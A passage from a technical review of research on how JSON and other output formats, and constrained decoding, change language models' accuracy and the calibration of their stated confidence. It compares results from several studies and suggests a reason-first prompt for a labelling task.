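The mask also rules out refusals. A model that would have started a refusal with probability 0.98 must still write the dict. Wang and colleagues dropped messages that led to refusals when retries failed. With constrained decoding, those messages would stay in the results, with numbers that the model would have been very unlikely to write without the mask.

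OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer constrained decoding. As *ExtractBench* (2026) describes, the user supplies a schema for the reply, and the service turns it into rules about which tokens may come next. Each service accepts only some kinds of schema, and a schema with 369 fields never produced valid output in *ExtractBench*'s tests. A dict with 60 numbers is much simpler. A schema can require a number for every label and limit its range. For example, *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) forces each stated confidence to be a whole number from 0 to 100. But an ordinary JSON schema can't require the numbers to add up to 1.

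### The start of the debate

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, under three levels of format restriction. The strictest was JSON mode, a setting that forces the reply to be valid JSON. The next only instructed the model to use a given format. In the loosest, the model answered in ordinary language and then converted its answer to the required format.

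Stricter formats generally lowered accuracy on mathematics and logic puzzles, but answering first and then converting the answer to the required format barely reduced it. On classification tasks, JSON mode did about as well as the other methods and sometimes better, and it made Gemini 1.5 Flash clearly more accurate at choosing among 49 diagnoses. Tam and colleagues suggest that the restriction helped by narrowing the possible answers.

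Some of the accuracy losses had little to do with JSON itself. On one puzzle, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode put the answer before the reasoning in every reply, so the reasoning could not inform the answer. Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 87.0% to 23.4% when the prompt specified the JSON fields, but about 60% of its JSON replies to these problems had parsing errors, so most of the drop probably came from unreadable JSON rather than wrong arithmetic.

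### The prompt and the decoder

Several research groups responded by designing decoders that avoid the distortion in the "loneliness" example, on the assumption that the mask does most of the damage. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested that assumption. They gave ten models the same questions with no required format, with a prompt that requested a format, and with the same prompt plus constrained decoding. If the accuracies are $A_{\text{free}}$, $A_{\text{asked}}$ and $A_{\text{masked}}$, the total loss splits into two parts:

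$$A_{\text{free}} - A_{\text{masked}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{free}} - A_{\text{asked}})}_{\text{cost of the prompt}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{asked}} - A_{\text{masked}})}_{\text{cost of the decoder}}$$

The questions covered competition mathematics, graduate science and logic puzzles, and the formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. For the six open models, the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and the decoder lowered it by another 1.6. Accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount in 39 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of them the prompt alone caused a significant drop.

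The next table gives results for some of the models with their reasoning mode off. The changes are in percentage points relative to the free reply, averaged over the three kinds of question and the formats tested.

| Model | Free reply | Format requested | Format also enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (open) | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B (open) | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
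| GPT-5.4-nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

Asking for a format did not lower average accuracy for three of the four commercial models. GPT-5.4-nano's large loss when the decoder enforced a format came from the three formats other than JSON. With enforced XML, its accuracy on mathematics problems fell by 59 points because it filled the answer field with placeholders, such as a statement that it would solve the problem by algebra. With enforced JSON, the change in its accuracy ranged from −2.0 to +4.4 points across tasks.

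In the open models, enforcing the format raised the share of valid replies from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. Lee and colleagues counted a right answer as correct even if its format was wrong. They attribute the drop to format requests shortening or redirecting the visible reasoning. Formatted replies were shorter than free ones 71% of the time, and right answers turned wrong most often where the length changed most. Overall, about a quarter of the right answers turned wrong under a required format. Some would have changed anyway, because the models answered each question once, at a sampling temperature of 1.

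A later paper, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), found the opposite pattern on 200 school mathematics problems, using three open models with five runs of each. Asking for JSON had little effect or raised accuracy, while constrained decoding lowered it by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. Lee and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B, on harder mathematics problems, and found that asking for JSON lowered its accuracy by 9.1 points and constrained decoding lowered it by another 6.5. How the loss divides between prompt and decoder therefore seems to depend on both the model and the task, and the averages of 3.9 and 1.6 aren't a general rule.

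Other comparisons are just as mixed. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), models extracted values from audio sources with the schema already in the prompt. Enforcing the schema as well changed accuracy by between −0.7 and +3.3 points for GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models. Schall and de Melo tested 11 models in *The Hidden Cost of Structure* and found that constrained decoding often helped base models but often hurt instruction-tuned models when they had to generate longer text. Almost everyone who uses the staged prompt will be using an instruction-tuned model, though for a much shorter reply.

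### Long schemas and hard problems

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found a much larger loss of accuracy in Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the models that Lee and colleagues had found unharmed. The models were tested on 100 of the hardest problems in a collection of competition mathematics. The plain prompt told the model to think step by step and then answer. The JSON prompt was 1,774 characters long and required fields including a restatement of the problem, an estimate of its difficulty, every known value with its unit and role, likely pitfalls, a check on each step and an alternative method. Haiku's accuracy fell from 88.7% with the plain prompt to 52.5% with JSON, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's went from 89.3% to 88.7%.

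To separate the effect of the format from that of the extra content, Fan wrote a prose prompt that requested nearly the same content without JSON. Haiku scored 80.7% with it, so the extra content lowered accuracy by 8 points and the JSON lowered it by another 28.

Most of Haiku's loss came from a limit of 2,048 tokens per reply. Haiku hit the limit on 49 of the 100 problems and got 45 of those wrong. With a limit of 4,096 tokens it scored 81.7%, and with 8,192 it scored 84.0%. The limit affected Sonnet much less because its solutions were shorter. On the problems that both models solved with the plain prompt, Sonnet's median solution took 94 tokens and Haiku's took 665.

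GPT-4o-mini fell from 62.3% to 34.3% without ever hitting the limit, so truncation doesn't explain its drop. Quadrupling the limit raised its accuracy only to about 36%. Fan argues that keeping track of brackets, fields and quotation marks uses some of the limited capacity a model needs for the mathematics, so accuracy falls only on problems that already strain that capacity. This fits the results on easier school problems, where the same schema changed the four models' accuracy by at most 4 points. But the schema also makes the model name its strategy and list every operation before it calculates anything, and a bad plan made too early could produce the same pattern.

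Sonnet's immunity did not hold when Fan later reran the long schema. It scored 60% and 63%, although its scores in the other conditions had hardly moved. Fan attributes the drop to a change in Anthropic's service and kept the original figure. Whatever the cause, anyone using that prompt during the rerun would have lost about 30 points.

Fan also tested Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model. With JSON, its accuracy fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on 133 competition problems and by 4.0 points on 198 graduate science questions. Neither drop was statistically significant on its own. The drop across both sets combined was significant, but Fan chose to combine them after seeing the results, and it was no longer significant when a third, much harder set of questions was added.

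### Why the two papers disagree about Haiku

The two papers used different problems, schemas and length limits. Fan's other tests of Haiku help show which of these differences mattered.

| Test of Claude Haiku 4.5 | Plain reply | JSON requested |
|---|---|---|
| Fan: school problems, long schema | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| Fan: hardest problems, two-field schema | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| Fan: hardest problems, long schema, 2,048 tokens | 88.7% | 52.5% |
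| Fan: hardest problems, long schema, 8,192 tokens | 88.7% | 84.0% |
| Lee and colleagues: mixed problems, two-field schema, 8,192 tokens | 91.8% | 92.9% |

In Fan's test, Haiku did badly only when a long schema was combined with problems that need long solutions, and a higher token limit removed most of the loss in accuracy. Lee and colleagues used only a reasoning field and an answer field, a mix of easier and harder problems, and a limit of 8,192 tokens, so their test had none of the conditions that hurt Haiku.

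The staged prompt's dict is short, which puts it closer to the harmless formats. But it has no reasoning field, and Fan also tested that case. When the prompt asked only for JSON containing the answer, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 56.3% to 17.0%. Adding a reasoning field raised it to 58.7%. Haiku and Sonnet lost no accuracy with the answer-only prompt. They may have solved the problems without writing out the steps, or they may have reasoned before the JSON despite the instruction.

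### Tests that found no effect

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, argue that earlier comparisons confused the effect of format with the effects of other differences between the prompts. They cite Will Kurt, who repeated Tam and colleagues' comparisons on the same datasets with better matched prompts and found that structured output improved the results.

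For their own test, they gave GPT-4o eight sets of reasoning tasks and asked for replies in plain text, JSON, XML or YAML. They repeated the tasks with several versions of the system prompt, used McNemar's test to compare each format with plain text, and pooled the results. They found no causal effect of the format in 43 of 48 cases.

The 48 cases are 24 comparisons (eight tasks and three formats), each counted at both the 5% and 10% significance levels. The format had a significant effect in 2 of the 24 at the 5% level and 3 at the 10% level. Chance alone would produce about 1.2 and 2.4 such effects. In one of the three, YAML improved accuracy on a letter puzzle from 94.0% to 97.7%.

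The format may have affected accuracy even though the effect wasn't significant. On a set of questions about running computer systems, GPT-4o's accuracy was 25% in plain text and 33% in JSON, and even this gap wasn't significant. The test was probably too small to detect the losses of 4 or 5 points that Lee and colleagues report.

Yuan and colleagues kept a reasoning field in every format, so they tested whether brackets and tags matter when the model can still reason in its reply. The brackets and tags mostly didn't matter for GPT-4o, and they consistently had no effect on OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it replies. Small open models were more sensitive, with effects in 7 of 24 cases. These results don't cover prompts that forbid an explanation, as the staged prompt does.

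### Reasoning first, formatting second

The usual remedy is to let the model reason freely and require the format only afterwards. Lee and colleagues tried this on the open models in two ways. In the first, they asked the question in one call without mentioning a format, then converted the answer in a second call. Compared with requiring the format from the start, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. The two-call method roughly doubles the number of tokens. In the second, they switched on the model's reasoning mode and kept a single call. The average gain was larger, at 9.2 points, but accuracy got significantly worse in 11 of the 72 comparisons.

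Fan prompted the model to solve the problem in ordinary language, write a separator and then reformat the solution as JSON, all in one reply.

| Model | Plain reply | JSON throughout | Reasoning first, then JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.0% | 54.3% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.6% | 37.4% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 42.0% | 58.3% |

By this measure, Haiku recovered about 80% of its loss and GPT-4o-mini about 87%, while GPT-4o did better than with a plain reply. But the JSON in the two-phase prompt was much shorter than the long schema. In a separate test, Haiku scored 86.0% with a schema of similar size and no separate reasoning phase, so the shorter schema could account for all of its recovery. GPT-4o-mini scored only 47.1% with that schema, so the remaining gain of nearly 10 points probably came from reasoning first.

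The same idea can work inside the decoder. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026), the model first writes an unrestricted draft $d$, and the software then applies the mask while the model writes the final reply $y$ with the draft in view:

$$d \sim p(d \mid x), \qquad y \sim p_{\text{mask}}(y \mid x, d)$$

By then, the model has usually reached an answer, so the valid tokens are already likely and the mask changes less. The method improved accuracy on mathematics and logic for models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

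Applied to the staged prompt, the remedy means moving the restriction from the whole reply to its last part. For the emotion dataset, the prompt could read:

> Read the message below. Discuss briefly which of these emotions fit it and why: sadness, joy, love, anger, fear, surprise. Name the best label and state the probability that it is correct. Then write RESULT on a line of its own. After that line, write only a Python dict that maps each emotion to the probability that it is the correct label. The probabilities must add up to 1.

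The user's software ignores everything up to RESULT and reads the dict. The model can now use the label and the confidence it has already written when it writes the distribution. A user who worries that a written label will bias the distribution towards that label can leave out the third sentence. The token limit has to leave room for the discussion, or the reply may end before the dict.

The work could be split into two calls. In the first, the model would write the discussion and give the six probabilities in any form. In the second, it would be asked to copy those probabilities unchanged into a dict, using constrained decoding. The software should check a sample of the copies, since constrained decoding guarantees valid syntax but not the right numbers.

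*Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) uses an intermediate format for multiple-choice questions about images. The model writes its chosen option, then a JSON object with a confidence from 0 to 100 for every option, and no other text. This takes only a few extra tokens, and the label is already in the context when the model writes the distribution, but there is still no room for reasoning.

### Short texts and fixed labels

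Most of these losses come from problems with long solutions, while Wang and colleagues tested the staged prompt on film reviews, short messages and voice requests. The closest evidence on such tasks comes from Cook and Song's *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026). They had open models sort texts, including customers' requests to a bank and sentences from film reviews, into 3 to 151 categories. The models didn't reason in any of the conditions. The table gives average accuracy for nine models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on five datasets.

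| Form of the reply | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Label in plain text | 72.4% |
| Label in JSON | 72.3% |
| Label, then confidence, in JSON | 72.2% |
| Confidence, then label, in JSON | 71.9% |
| Label in plain text, enforced | 72.3% |
| Label in JSON, enforced | 71.5% |
| Letter instead of the label, in plain text | 67.1% |
| Letter instead of the label, in JSON | 68.6% |

Asking for JSON made almost no difference to accuracy, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by less than a point. Asking for a confidence didn't matter either. Only replacing the label names with letters clearly lowered accuracy, and the staged prompt doesn't do that. For this kind of task, the instruction to write a dict probably has little effect on accuracy. But Cook and Song used one prompt for each method and dataset, and none of their prompts asked for a full distribution, which is a longer reply than a label and a number.

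This comparison doesn't show how much banning explanations lowers accuracy, because none of the models wrote one. The effect depends on how much reasoning the labels require. In Lin's test with invented categories, a reasoning field before the label greatly improved GPT-4.1's accuracy, so a ban would have done a lot of harm there. Labelling a request to lower the volume takes much less reasoning. The effect can also vary widely within one test. In Fan's multiple-choice test, a schema with a field for analysing the options raised Haiku's accuracy by 15 points on law but lowered it by 13 on physics, where the steps have to follow from one another.

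### What format does to stated confidence

A format that removes reasoning can worsen a model's calibration by lowering its accuracy, even if its stated confidence stays the same. If the model is overconfident at every confidence level, each percentage point of accuracy it loses adds a point of expected calibration error (ECE), unless its confidence falls too.

In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026), small fine-tuned models stopped reasoning altogether when the prompt required the answer inside tags. Their accuracy on answerable questions was 46% to 78%, compared with 89% to 99% when the request was in ordinary language. With the tags, the main group of models stated an average confidence of 84.0% but got only 57.2% of their answers right. These models had learned to state confidences near two fixed values, so an ordinary model might lower its confidence more.

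Cook and Song measured confidence more directly, varying where it appeared in the JSON and whether the model wrote it as a percentage or as one of five phrases. They converted the phrases, which ranged from "Not at all confident" to "Completely confident", into percentages from 20% to 100%.

| Form of the confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage before the label | 0.217 | 0.618 | 0.241 |
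| Percentage after the label | 0.212 | 0.658 | 0.231 |
| Phrase before the label | 0.167 | 0.606 | 0.222 |
| Phrase after the label | 0.150 | 0.636 | 0.202 |

Putting the label first gave better results on all three measures, whichever scale the model used. This somewhat supports the first two steps of the staged prompt, as long as the model writes them down. Phrases improved calibration more than putting the label first did, but they made the confidences slightly less able to separate right labels from wrong ones, probably because there were only five phrases. Using letters for the labels also hurt, raising ECE from 0.212 to 0.248 when a percentage followed the label.

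A change of scale can also alter which answers receive high confidence. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* compares three ways of asking for confidence: a whole number from 0 to 100, one of five phrases, and a choice between answering and passing, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. The three should correlate strongly if they measure the same thing, but the correlations were 0.126 between numbers and phrases, −0.069 between numbers and passing, and 0.247 between phrases and passing.

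Part of the reason is that 87% of the confidence numbers were 90 or higher, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. But the models' decisions about whether to answer were also inconsistent with their stated confidence. Under this scoring, answering is worthwhile whenever confidence is above two thirds, yet the models declined to answer 26.8% of the questions on which they gave a confidence of 90 or higher.

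Small changes in wording appear to matter much less than a change of scale. In *Look It Up* (2025), GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet rated 100 answers under two differently worded requests for a confidence between 0 and 1, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.84 to 0.88.

Format also affects the alternatives to stated confidence. The short-answer instruction that Kim and Kang tested changed the difference in ECE between stated confidence and token probability by 0.175 on average. Confidence based on repeated sampling could change too. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) reports that models asked to name one item from a large category, such as a tree, gave more conventional answers on average in a data format than in prose. Only six of the 44 models changed significantly when analysed individually, but all six moved towards the most common answer.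 If the same happened with labels, repeated samples in JSON would agree more often, which would look like higher confidence.
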